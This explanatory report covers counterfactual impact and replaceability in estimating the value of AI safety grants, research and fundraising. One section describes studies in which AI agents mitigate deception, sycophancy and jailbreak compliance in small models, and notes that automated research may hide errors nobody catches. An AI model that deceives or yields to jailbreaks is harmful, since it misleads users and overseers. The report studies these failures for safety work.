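# Counterfactual impact and replaceability in estimates of what AI safety work achieves

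## What counterfactual impact is and how it enters a risk estimate

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, the outcome at stake is usually the probability of a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. For a grant, a hire or a law, then:

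counterfactual impact = risk without the intervention − risk with it

The essay *Shapley values* defines counterfactual impact in general as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without the agent. Here we instead subtract the risk with the agent from the risk without the agent, because less risk is better.

Reports of results often leave out this subtraction and give only the claimed effect, which is the result credited to an intervention before anyone asks what would have happened anyway. For example, a foundation pays for a team that builds a test to catch deceptive behaviour in AI models, and lists the test among its achievements. But another team might have been six months away from building the same test. GiveWell, an American organisation that estimates which charities do the most good per dollar, gives an invented example in *Revisiting leverage* (2018).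 A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. The claimed effect is therefore 1,000 lives, and the counterfactual impact is 750.

A model of AI risk can calculate counterfactual impact explicitly by comparing the risk with and without a policy. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts from a reference path on which an AI laboratory gives 50 percent of its computing power to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Moving some of the customers' share into safety research, most of it early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, an impact of 24 percentage points. If the reference path is less dangerous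 to begin with, the probability falls from 25 to 14 percent, an impact of 11 points. Gan calls this a conditional scenario built from risk judgments and does not offer it as an estimate. The impact also depends on what the laboratory would have done without the policy, and is smaller if it was going to raise its safety share anyway.

### The terms

The *baseline* is what would have happened without the action, including how other people would have responded. If a foundation funds a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the team would otherwise have applied to another funder and been accepted, the baseline includes that other funder's grant.

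*Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would have supplied the same work, money or decision. If a laboratory's second choice for a safety post is nearly as good as its first, the person it hires is highly replaceable. The idea is best known from career advice, where the stock example is a surgeon whose patients another surgeon would have saved. EA Forum's *Replaceability* extends it to donations and fundraising. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) The entry also notes that it is often unclear how far replaceability applies to a given action.

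*Displacement* means money or labour that moves elsewhere because the intervention took its place; donors also call it funging. For example, a government institute funds an alignment project, and a foundation that had set money aside for the project spends it on a conference instead. *Leverage* is the opposite, an action that draws in money or effort that would not otherwise have come. For example, a foundation offers to pay half the cost of a computing cluster for safety researchers, and a company agrees to pay the other half because of the offer. Claims of leverage deserve some suspicion because, as GiveWell (2011) observed, the higher the leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging the donor. In the cluster example, the company could also claim that its half drew in the foundation's.

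*Acceleration* means bringing forward something that would have happened later anyway, such as when a grant gets a monitoring method published in 2027 that a company would have published in 2029. People who agree that a field has made progress can still disagree about whether a particular group accelerated it. In an EA Forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one participant defended the progress of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Another thought the sceptic doubted whether the AI safety community had started interpretability earlier or made it grow faster. Better interpretability results would not settle that doubt, because it concerns the baseline, which is how the field would have developed without that community.

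The *counterfactual share*, written k, is the fraction of the claimed effect that would not have happened without the intervention. If a training programme reports that ten graduates took safety jobs, and six of them would have found such jobs anyway, k is 0.4. Organisations in other fields publish similar figures. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Influenced Giving Reports* put one programme's grants at $6.3 million between January 2019 and March 2025, and estimate that $3.8 million of this would not otherwise have gone to the neglected causes the programme supports. That gives a k of about 0.6, based on the organisation's assessment of its own work. Usually k lies between 0 and 1. It is negative if the intervention displaced something better, and it can exceed 1 through leverage, when the intervention brings in extra money and the claimed effect leaves out what that money bought.

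### The break-even probability

A cost-benefit decision may not need a precise probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody knows to within a factor of several. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that for their argument it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. It is therefore more useful to work out that threshold, and the calculation should include k.

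Let P be the probability of catastrophe if nobody does the work in question. The work cuts this probability by a fraction e, so with the intervention the risk is P(1 − e). Without the intervention, other people would still have achieved a share 1 − k of the effect, so the risk would have been P(1 − (1 − k)e). Subtract the first from the second and what remains is k·e·P. If avoiding the catastrophe protects a value L, the intervention is worth k·e·P·L in expectation. It is worth its cost C when that product exceeds C, which is to say when

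P > C / (k·e·L)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a programme costs $100 million, reduces the probability of catastrophe by a relative 0.1% (e = 0.1%), and protects $10 trillion (L), so that e·L is $10 billion. If nobody else would have done any of the work, k = 1 and the programme pays for itself once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1%. If three quarters of the effect would have come about anyway, k = 0.25 and the threshold rises to 4%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should therefore fund the programme in the first case but not in the second, even if their views on AI and the quality of the research are the same in both.

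The $10 trillion is a modest value for L. At $10 million a life, a figure American agencies commonly use, it equals one million lives, whereas Shulman and Thornley reserve the term "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people. With an L on that scale, the threshold is so low that a k of 0.25 will rarely change a yes to a no. But k still matters when choosing between two programmes, because L is the same for both and the one with four times the k does four times as much.

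Economists have estimated the other terms and mostly left k out. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that justified spending depends on the product of three things: how effective spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people's remaining lives are worth. Cautious values for all three justify spending about 1.8 percent of GDP. The best budget is zero if a certain product of effectiveness and willingness to pay falls below 1. That product is 3 under his central assumptions, and it falls to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective. In a third of his simulations, the best budget is zero. The spender in this model is society as a whole, which has no other funder to displace, so k doesn't apply. For a single foundation operating among other funders, a k of 0.2 lowers the return exactly as much as a fivefold loss of effectiveness would.

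*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, goes further in the same direction. Its social planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a risk of about 1 percent. That figure assumes the risk is removed completely and with certainty, in effect e = 1 and k = 1. We can learn a good deal about L from it, but very little about whether any particular grant is worth making.

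The formula simplifies by treating e as the same fraction at every level of risk. In Gan's model, the same policy cuts risk by a smaller fraction when risk is high: by 32 percent when it falls from 75 to 51 percent, compared with 44 percent when it falls from 25 to 14 percent. This is because, when catastrophe is very likely, a world that escapes one moment of danger often suffers catastrophe at a later one. For thresholds of a few percent, the resulting error is negligible.

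### The baseline is a forecast

Once the foundation has paid the grant, no one can observe what would have happened if it had refused. A good audit can establish that the team delivered the test and that laboratories use it, but this is evidence only about the claimed effect. The baseline depends on what other people would have decided after a refusal, so any figure for k, even one produced years later, depends on a forecast of their behaviour.

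The easiest way to get this forecast wrong is to assume that everyone else would have acted the same way. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that A's impact should be measured against what B and C would have done if A had not acted, rather than what they did in reality. In the essay's example, a charity commits $1 million to mosquito nets, but a British government department would have spent $500,000 on nets if the charity had stayed out. The charity therefore added $500,000 of nets, plus whatever good the department did with the money it kept. Assuming that the department's spending would not have changed would credit the charity with the full $1 million of nets.

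GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) estimates a 20 percent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for a certain programme of preventive medicine in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell did not. For the same programme in Togo, the chance is 65 percent. Largely for that reason, GiveWell rates the programme as about 30 times as valuable as plain cash transfers in Sokoto, but only about 11 times as valuable in Togo. When a reader asked in the comments why the figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80, GiveWell replied that the numbers are subjective guesses, which it publishes with ranges, and that it has occasionally checked whether programmes it declined to fund found money elsewhere.

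That last check is about as close as a funder gets to seeing a baseline, and it works only for projects the funder turned down. The usual alternative is to ask people what they would have done. In August 2026, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, announced the results of applying a common method to such estimates from 22 organisations that steer donors towards effective charities. Among organisations with roughly similar surveys, differences in method accounted for about 60 percent of the apparent difference in counterfactual estimates. It is therefore hard to compare a k from one organisation's survey with a k from another's. AI safety has fewer funders and more unusual projects than global health, so its forecasts should probably have even wider ranges.

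An estimate of k should average over the possible baselines rather than use only the likeliest one. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that somebody else would have done all of the $100 million programme's work at the same time, and a 40 percent chance that nobody would have done any of it. A funder who considers only the likelier baseline sets k at zero and refuses to fund the programme at any level of risk. The average over both baselines is 0.4, which makes the programme worth its cost if the risk is above 2.5 percent. Real cases have more possible baselines (the work comes two years late, or comes in a worse version, or a company does it and keeps it secret), and each needs its own probability and its own value of k.

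Averaging k on its own can also mislead, because the worlds in which AI is most dangerous may be the ones in which the danger is obvious and safety work gets plenty of money from other sources. Suppose, again for illustration, that two worlds are equally likely, one with an 8 percent risk and a k of 0.1, and the other with a 2 percent risk and a k of 0.7. The average risk is 5 percent and the average k is 0.4, and multiplying them gives 2 percent, twice the 1 percent that the programme needs. But risk and k have to be multiplied within each world before averaging, which gives 1.1 percent, only just enough for the programme to pass.

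### Marginal effect, total effect and credit

"What did AI safety funding achieve?" can mean at least three things, and they have different answers.

Counterfactual impact can mean the effect of one more grant, researcher or month of work, given everything else already under way. A foundation deciding on an application needs this number. It can also mean the effect of the whole programme compared with a world that has none of it, which a government needs when it considers closing an institute. The effect of one more unit differs from the average effect per unit because returns diminish. In Jones's central case, society spends 15.8 percent of GDP on mitigation and the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. His formula implies that the first percentage point of GDP removes about 0.033 percentage points of risk and the last removes about 0.012, so judging the next dollar by the average so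 far would overrate it. The break-even formula works for either kind of impact, provided that C, k and e all describe the same thing. Nearly any grant would pass if its cost were paired with the effect of the whole field.

Individual impacts also do not add up to the total. If four organisations were each necessary to pass an AI safety law, each one's counterfactual impact is the whole law, so their impacts sum to four laws even though the four together achieved only one. The sum can instead be smaller than the total. If two laboratories were each about to publish the same safety method, neither made a difference alone, but the method would not exist without at least one of them.

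Dividing totals like these among the contributors is a way to assign credit, such as praise or prize money, and the Shapley value is the best-known rule for doing it. But a share of credit can be a bad guide to action. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes an act that costs $2 and tips a project worth $1 billion from failure to success. Someone who counts only a billionth of the credit values the act at $1 and doesn't do it, so the $1 billion is lost. Commenters on the essay objected that people who each count the whole effect as their own may all join one project when separate projects would have done more good. The author replied that a correct count of counterfactual impact includes the gain from coordinating with others. One critic accepted this in theory but doubted that organisations calculate that way in practice.

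## Research that others would have done later

If another team would have done the same research later, a grant only makes it happen sooner, and its value is the time gained. The same is true of a training programme whose alumni report publishing sooner, early grants to a research group such as Timaeus, and a law passed a year earlier than it otherwise would have been. The value of that time depends on when the work has to be ready.

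### What six months are worth

Here, the critical date is the last moment when safety work can still change the outcome. It might be the day a laboratory deploys a system that it can no longer correct. Nobody knows when that will be, so for illustration we assume it is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 60 months.

A funded team publishes a method for detecting deception in month 12, and another team would have published the same method in month 18. If the critical date falls before month 12, the method is too late either way, and if it falls after month 18, the method is in time either way. The grant matters only if the date falls in the six months between, which has a probability of 6/60, or 10 percent. In general, if the date is spread evenly over H months, a gain of g months matters with probability

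g / H

provided that the later publication would still have come within the H months. The funded team's method is in time with probability 48/60, or 80 percent, and the grant accounts for 10 of those 80 points, so k = 0.125. For the $100 million programme described earlier, a k of that size raises the break-even risk from 1 percent to 8 percent.

A researcher who enters the field six months early is a different case, because she produces something every month until the critical date. If she starts today, her expected working time before the date is H/2, or 30 months. If she starts in month 6, it is (H − g)²/2H, or 24.3 months. The early start therefore adds 5.7 months (not quite six, because the date might arrive before the six months are up). That is 19 percent of the 30 months:

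k = 1 − (1 − g/H)² = 0.19

The increase is 23 percent of the 24.3 months she would have worked anyway. The formula counts every month as equally productive. If her monthly output grew in proportion to her experience, k would be 0.27, because starting early makes her six months more experienced at any given date.

A nearer critical date makes the same six months more valuable:

| Critical date spread evenly over | Chance that a result six months early matters | Expected working time, early start against late start | k for the researcher |
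|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 25% | 12 against 6.75 months | 0.44 |
| 60 months | 10% | 30 against 24.3 months | 0.19 |
| 120 months | 5% | 60 against 54.15 months | 0.10 |

But a nearer date is also easier to miss. If the date falls within 24 months, a result that arrives in month 20 instead of month 26 has a 17 percent chance of mattering, and one that arrives in month 30 has none.

Suppose laboratories take 24 months to put a published method into use. The gap between the two teams then runs from month 36 to month 42, and the chance that the critical date falls inside it is still 10 percent. But the chance that the method is in use by the critical date drops from 80 to 40 percent, so k doubles to 0.25 although the grant does as much good as before. This is a reason to compare values of k only together with the claimed effects they belong to. If adoption takes 45 months, half of the gap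 lies beyond the last possible date and the grant's chance of mattering falls to 5 percent. If it takes 48 months, that chance is zero.

The calculation so far assumes that the other team's date is known. If there is instead a 90 percent chance that somebody follows within six months and a 10 percent chance that nobody does before the critical date, the expected impact is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17 percentage points. Nearly half of that comes from the unlikely case in which nobody follows, so the estimate depends a good deal on how often a result that one team misses is not found by anyone else.

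### How soon others reach the same result

Sociologists have long cited simultaneous discoveries, such as calculus and natural selection, as evidence that discoveries are nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, accepted this idea but cautioned that while we know which scientists made the same discovery, we usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. We therefore don't know how many people have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. A discovery may be likely only because many people are working on it, so a funder who cuts "duplicate" projects because they expect the discovery anyway may make it less likely.

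We also can't infer how common independent discovery is from lists of famous cases. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at some point in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, that implies about 2.5 percent per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every solved protein in a shared database before publishing, separate teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9 percent of cases. Among American patent applications, the figure is about 0.02 percent.

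If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing an abandoned idea in any given year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. For ideas that everyone can see are important, the annual chance might be 10 percent, which lowers the 20-year figure to 12 percent. The 10 percent rate is an assumption from New Things Under the Sun, but some evidence suggests that more researchers do pursue important ideas. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

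In the 60-month model, a 2.5 percent annual chance of rediscovery gives a k of about 0.94 for a result available today, and a 10 percent chance gives about 0.78. Assuming that somebody else is six months behind on average implies an annual chance of about 86 percent, far higher than any of these studies found.

I would not apply the 0.94 to AI safety without adjustment, because an ordinary paper that nobody else would have written is often one that nobody needed. More people tend to pursue the results with the largest effects, so a high k tends to come with a small claimed effect. The exception is work whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people are looking for such results, so a missed one may stay undiscovered for decades. The counts also cover only repeats of the same discovery, but a laboratory that lacks one method for detecting deception may manage with a different one.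 This makes the work more replaceable than the counts suggest.

Researchers' deaths show more directly what happens when a researcher is missing. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared 3,076 subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived, and measured how the gap in publications changed after the death. Publications by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, enough to fully offset the decline within five years. Total publications rose by about 5.2 percent, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish confidently from no change.

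Azoulay and colleagues left the star's own papers out of the counts, so although the result makes even stars look replaceable, it doesn't show that anyone made up for those papers. The newcomers also didn't continue the star's programme. They came mostly from other fields, drew on different literature and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. They had apparently stayed out earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a living leader. Funding a dominant figure in AI safety could likewise keep out people who would have done better work (a negative k, in the extreme case). Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and AI safety is much younger and smaller. A field that takes five years to recover may also recover too late, because the model covers only 60 months.

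### Would somebody else have developed RLHF?

The best-documented dispute of this kind in AI safety concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards harder alignment problems. RLHF was later used in training ChatGPT, and critics argued that by developing it, safety researchers had sped up the race they were worried about.

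Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that doing it early let people start on the next problem. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His main critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with most of that. The critic also argued that RLHF was not inevitable, because the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, and much of its staff came from the same team.

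Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good without him. The critic objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued that it was speeding up commercialisation. They also disagreed about the nearest substitute, training a model on good example dialogues. Christiano thought this would have produced nearly the same ChatGPT. The critic thought it was much worse and cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which one observer guessed had been trained without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

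Christiano and the critic came closer to agreement once they estimated the delay in weeks. Christiano had objected that "replaceability is a huge correction term" and that the question was how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long. When he learned that the critic was counting the $10 billion against a total of $200 to $500 billion, he accepted that as plausible. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16. RLHF's share of that delay would be smaller. I find the critic's point about missing pipelines fairly good evidence that RLHF would have come noticeably later without OpenAI's safety team, but poor evidence about what would have happened once chatbots were visibly worth billions, when many more people would have had a reason to try.

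If replaceability reduces a project's harm, it must also reduce the benefit. Another commenter argued that if people would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was simply neutral. Christiano replied that ["Doing things sooner and in a different way matters"], and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He is right, but then the months gained have to count toward both the harm and the benefit. Suppose a project brings the critical date forward by one week, and 1,000 people are working on safety. Together they lose about 230 months of work, roughly what 40 researchers add by starting six months early. Christiano's defence is that far fewer people were doing such work in 2018, so losing a week meant losing less work.

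The objection he found most compelling was that finishing one step of research two years early may gain nothing if the next step can't begin until larger models exist. Much of the follow-up work that RLHF was meant to make possible did not work well on models of GPT-3's size and seems to have started working only later. He had misjudged, by a factor of about 100, the model size needed for techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

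### What automated research does to the baseline

AI agents, as well as other people, could do the research that a safety researcher would have done. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this kind of replacement in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August paper from Anthropic's research programme. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, running them and improving their scores on several benchmarks. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

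Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares automated agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The humans contributed 30 ideas on seven of the alignment failures studied, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The gap was large on deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the distance to a perfect score and the humans closed 20 percent.

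Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. The humans submitted one idea each time and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every run. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The experiment does show that this sort of search has become cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, so a full run of five agents costs less than $1,000 before computing hardware, while eight hours of a researcher's time at the paper's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200.

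Automated research can change k drastically for someone deciding what to work on now. Suppose a result is due in month 12, no other human team would reach it before the critical date, and that date is equally likely to fall at any point in a 60-month period. The result's claimed effect and its counterfactual impact are then both 80 percentage points. If automated researchers would reach the same result in month 24, the impact falls to 20 points and k falls from 1 to 0.25. Historical rates of rediscovery are no guide here, because every past rediscovery needed a person with time to spare. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe alignment as having far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Cheap automated labour could work through this backlog quickly, and they say that automating such research is already practical. Their own agents outperformed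 humans at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, but The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the gains vanished in production.

The case for working now anyway is that the agents relied on human work. People had chosen the failures and supplied the benchmarks, and the agents began by reading a survey of earlier research. When Chen and colleagues let them optimise against a single benchmark instead of several, the improvements did not generalise. Starting the agents from a human idea brought no benefit, but Chen and colleagues note that this doesn't test whether human ideas help, because the agents without one had read the same literature. A good benchmark that appears six months early could therefore bring forward every method that automated researchers find with it, which would make it more valuable than getting any one of those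 methods six months early.

Automated systems may learn to build benchmarks too, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect slower progress there. Many important alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a laboratory could become confident in a system that is not safe. Human work on catching such errors has to be ready before laboratories start relying on automated research, so it may be needed early, and it is doubtful that the agents it is meant to check could replace the people doing it.

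## Funding that displaces other funders

If a second funder would have paid for a project anyway, a grant to that project can still do good, because the second funder can spend its money on something else. How much good the grant does depends on what the second funder pays for instead.

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund project A, a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If the foundation refuses, another funder pays with probability q. (Assume for now that neither holds back in the hope that the other will pay.)

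- With probability 1 − q, nobody else would have paid. Project A happens only because of the grant, which adds A's full value, V(A).
- With probability q, the other funder would have paid. Project A goes ahead either way, but the other funder now has money for its next choice, project B. The grant adds V(B).

If A and B cost the same, then

net value = (1 − q)·V(A) + q·V(B)

and dividing by V(A) gives the counterfactual share:

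k = 1 − q + q·V(B)/V(A)

For example, suppose q is 0.4 and B is half as valuable as A. The net value is 0.6·V(A) + 0.4·0.5·V(A), or 0.8·V(A). For the $100 million programme described earlier, a k of 0.8 raises the break-even risk from 1 to 1.25 percent. Multiplying V(A) by 1 − q alone would give 0.6·V(A), which is correct only if B is worthless, because it counts the displaced money as lost.

If B is better than A, displacement helps. With V(B) at 1.5 times V(A) and q still 0.4, the net value is 1.2·V(A). This can happen when the two funders disagree, for instance because the other funder prefers large, established teams and would fund a promising small one only with money left over. But a foundation that believes B is better should usually just fund B, which is worth 1.5·V(A) if nobody else would have paid for it. Funding A to free up the other funder's money for B makes sense mainly when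 the foundation can't pay for B directly.

Funding a safety project can free another funder's money for something harmful. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI company would otherwise have paid for the project from its safety budget. If an outside funder pays instead, the company might spend the savings on making its models more capable. If that does as much harm as the project does good, the expected value of the outside funding is only 20% of the project's value, because a 40% chance of causing that harm is subtracted from a 60% chance of adding the project's full value.

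Funding B may in turn displace a third funder's money. Suppose there is again a 40 percent chance that someone else would have paid for B, and that this third funder's next choice is half as good as B. B's net value then falls from 0.5 to 0.4 of V(A), and the grant's net value falls from 0.8 to 0.76 of V(A). Following the chain further changes little, so most of the effort should go into estimating q and V(B).

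### How GiveWell estimates displacement

GiveWell has revised its treatment of other funders several times. In 2011 it counted every dollar equally, whoever spent it, because it thought this simple approach left the least room for error. From 2014 to 2016 it discounted some contributions from others that it thought would otherwise have been put to poorer use. For example, it counted the time teachers spent handing out deworming tablets at half its value, and ignored what drug companies spent on donating the tablets.

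GiveWell later explained that by the end of 2016 its model contained a handful of such adjustments, which were difficult to find and check. At the end of 2017 it replaced them with explicit estimates for every charity it recommended. It now estimates the probability that a charity causes governments or aid agencies to spend more or less on a programme, and the value of what they would have bought otherwise. In the invented pill example from the start of this report, the 2011 method divides the full $10,000 by 1,000 lives, for a cost of $10 per life saved. Discounting the government's half by 50 percent lowers this to $7.50. The current method divides the charity's own $5,000 by the 750 lives that would not otherwise have been saved, or about $6.67 per life.

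The change moved GiveWell's estimates in both directions. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, looked twice as cost-effective as it did when all costs were counted equally. Governments and drug companies bore about 60 percent of its programmes' costs, and GiveWell expected that they would otherwise have used most of those resources less well. The estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, fell to 0.8 times its previous value. GiveWell thought there was only about a 40 percent chance that a marginal net distribution would go unfunded without the foundation, which makes q about 0.6. That is consistent with the 0.8 if the displaced funders' next choice was about two thirds as good as nets, although the 0.8 also reflects some government costs.

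For GiveWell's malaria medicine programme, q is 0.20 in Sokoto and 0.65 in Togo. GiveWell also estimates that money freed at the Global Fund, one of the two large malaria funders, does about 14 percent as much good as the same money spent on the programme. If the same holds for the other funder, k is 0.83 in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo. If Sokoto had Togo's k, its rating would fall from 30 times cash transfers to about 16. GiveWell rates Togo at about 11, so other differences must explain the gap between 16 and 11. Cost may be one of them. In a guide to its impact estimates, GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) puts a full course of the medicine at $12 per child in Togo and $6 in Borno, another Nigerian state.

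GiveWell's estimates of q come from conversations with government officials, other funders and experts. It sometimes has better evidence for V(B). It looked at how the Global Fund had reallocated unused money, and concluded that a freed dollar there does about 4.5 times as much good as a dollar of cash transfers. The figure is about 2 for Gavi, which funds vaccines in poor countries, because Gavi has been good at raising money and one more dollar makes less difference to it. GiveWell's usual bar for its own grants is 10 times cash transfers, so freed money does a bit less than half as much good at the Global Fund as a grant at that bar, and about a fifth as much at Gavi.

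No AI safety funder appears to publish anything similar, although the Global Fund method of checking what a funder did with the money when a grant fell through would also work for AI safety. GiveWell's method covers only short-term reactions, so it misses cases in which a charity demonstrates a programme and a government later takes it over. AI safety estimates would need to include such cases, because philanthropists who pay for tests of AI models often hope that governments will take over the testing.

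Displacement can also happen inside a single funder's budget. In an example from GiveWell's guide, GiveWell has $15 million to allocate. Its first choice is a vitamin A programme that needs $5 million, and its second is a net distribution that needs $20 million. If a donor gives $50 to the vitamin A programme, GiveWell gives that programme $50 less and the net distribution $50 more, so in effect q is 1 and the donor's money pays for nets.

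A small donor to AI safety can easily end up in the same position. The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Alexander Berger writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does about the same good in any of its funds, but that many of its best grants were far above its bar. If one of those grants is five times as valuable as a marginal one, and Coefficient would certainly have made it, a donor who pays for it instead has a k of 0.2. The donor would have done as much good by paying for one of Coefficient's marginal grants, and may do more by finding a project that Coefficient has missed.

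### Moving other people's money

Charity evaluators, donor advisers and founders who raise money for their own projects mostly influence what other people do with their money. Someone who persuades a funder to move M dollars from B to A adds

M × (value per dollar of A − value per dollar of B)

Abraham Rowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, argues that people who care about cost-effectiveness pay too little attention to the counterfactual, meaning what the money would otherwise have funded. In his example, an adviser can move $1 million of an effective donor's money from a project that produces 95 units of value per dollar to one that produces 105, or move $1 million of a conventional foundation's money from a useless project to one that produces 10. Either move adds 10 million units, although the foundation's new project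 produces only about a tenth as much value per dollar as the donor's.

Rowe gives the real example of a programme on wild animal welfare in New York City, funded by a community foundation there. Readers asked whether a city was a sensible place for such work, since far more wild animals live elsewhere. Rowe thinks it is better to compare the programme with what the foundation would otherwise have funded, such as community gardens. By the same reasoning, an AI safety group that raises $1 million from a foundation that usually funds opera may add much more than an identical group that raises it from Coefficient's AI budget.

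Conventional foundations rarely change their minds. Caroline Mills, a fundraiser with a decade of experience, replied that bringing in such donors can take years and fails far more often than it succeeds. If the adviser in Rowe's example succeeds half the time with the effective donor and one time in 20 with the conventional foundation, the expected gains are 5 million units from the donor and 500,000 from the foundation. Rowe says he has seen no formal analysis of how much harder it is to persuade conventional foundations.

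The best projects may also differ from each other by much more than 95 and 105 do. If one AI safety grant produces 300 units per dollar and another produces 100, moving money from the second to the first adds 200 units per dollar, twenty times as much as in Rowe's conventional case. Rowe accepts that this is possible, but it helps only if the adviser can tell which grant is better. Another commenter observed that an adviser who moves money between two strong options is more likely to move it the wrong way. AI safety has no measure comparable to deaths from malaria, so small differences between good grants are mostly noise, which makes Rowe's argument stronger in AI safety than in global health.

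Rowe finds the objection about talent fairly strong. If skilled researchers spend two years on a mediocre project because an opera foundation will pay for it, the project diverts almost no money from other safety work, but it takes up time the researchers could have spent on better projects. He concludes that his argument applies mostly to advisers and evaluators, who can redirect money without tying up researchers.

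### Applicants who narrowly missed a grant

Economists can track what happens to the thousands of applicants whom science agencies reject. The best-known study of this kind, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), used all applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for standard research grants between 1980 and 2000.

Reviewers score each application, and the NIH broadly funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. An applicant who just makes the cutoff is probably about as good as one who just misses it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity. The NIH sometimes departs from the ranking, and rejected applicants can apply again, so the cutoff doesn't fully determine who gets a grant. Jacob and Lefgren therefore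 used an instrumental-variable estimate, which relies only on differences in funding that come from the cutoff.

An NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Jacob and Lefgren think this fits a competitive market for research funding, in which a scientist who loses an NIH grant finds another source.

The 7 percent is measured against everything the applicant published, including papers that had nothing to do with the grant, so it should not be read as k. If one extra paper is a 7 percent increase, the applicant would have published about 14 papers without the grant. If the grantee's final report credited five papers to the grant, k for those papers would be 0.2, or one extra paper out of five.

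Even that would understate what the NIH's money added to science, because the comparison covers only the applicants' own work. If a rejected scientist gets the money from a private foundation, the foundation has less for somebody else, whose unwritten papers don't appear in the data. A near-miss study can therefore estimate (1 − q)·V(A), but it leaves out q·V(B), which the NIH would also need to know.

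Two other comparisons also found little effect on output. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports that articles and citations rose no more among Russian medical researchers who won grants than among rejected applicants. Combining the Russian data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small effect, but the paper attributes it to the growing output of young scientists who were already publishing a lot.

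*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compares winners of early-career awards in Britain with unsuccessful candidates, weighted so that the two groups resemble each other. The winners published no more and were cited no more, but they went on to raise significantly more research income, especially for projects they led themselves. Some of that income might otherwise have gone to other researchers. An AI safety group that wins its first large grant and then attracts others can call the later grants leverage, but if those funders' budgets were fixed, other groups received that much less.

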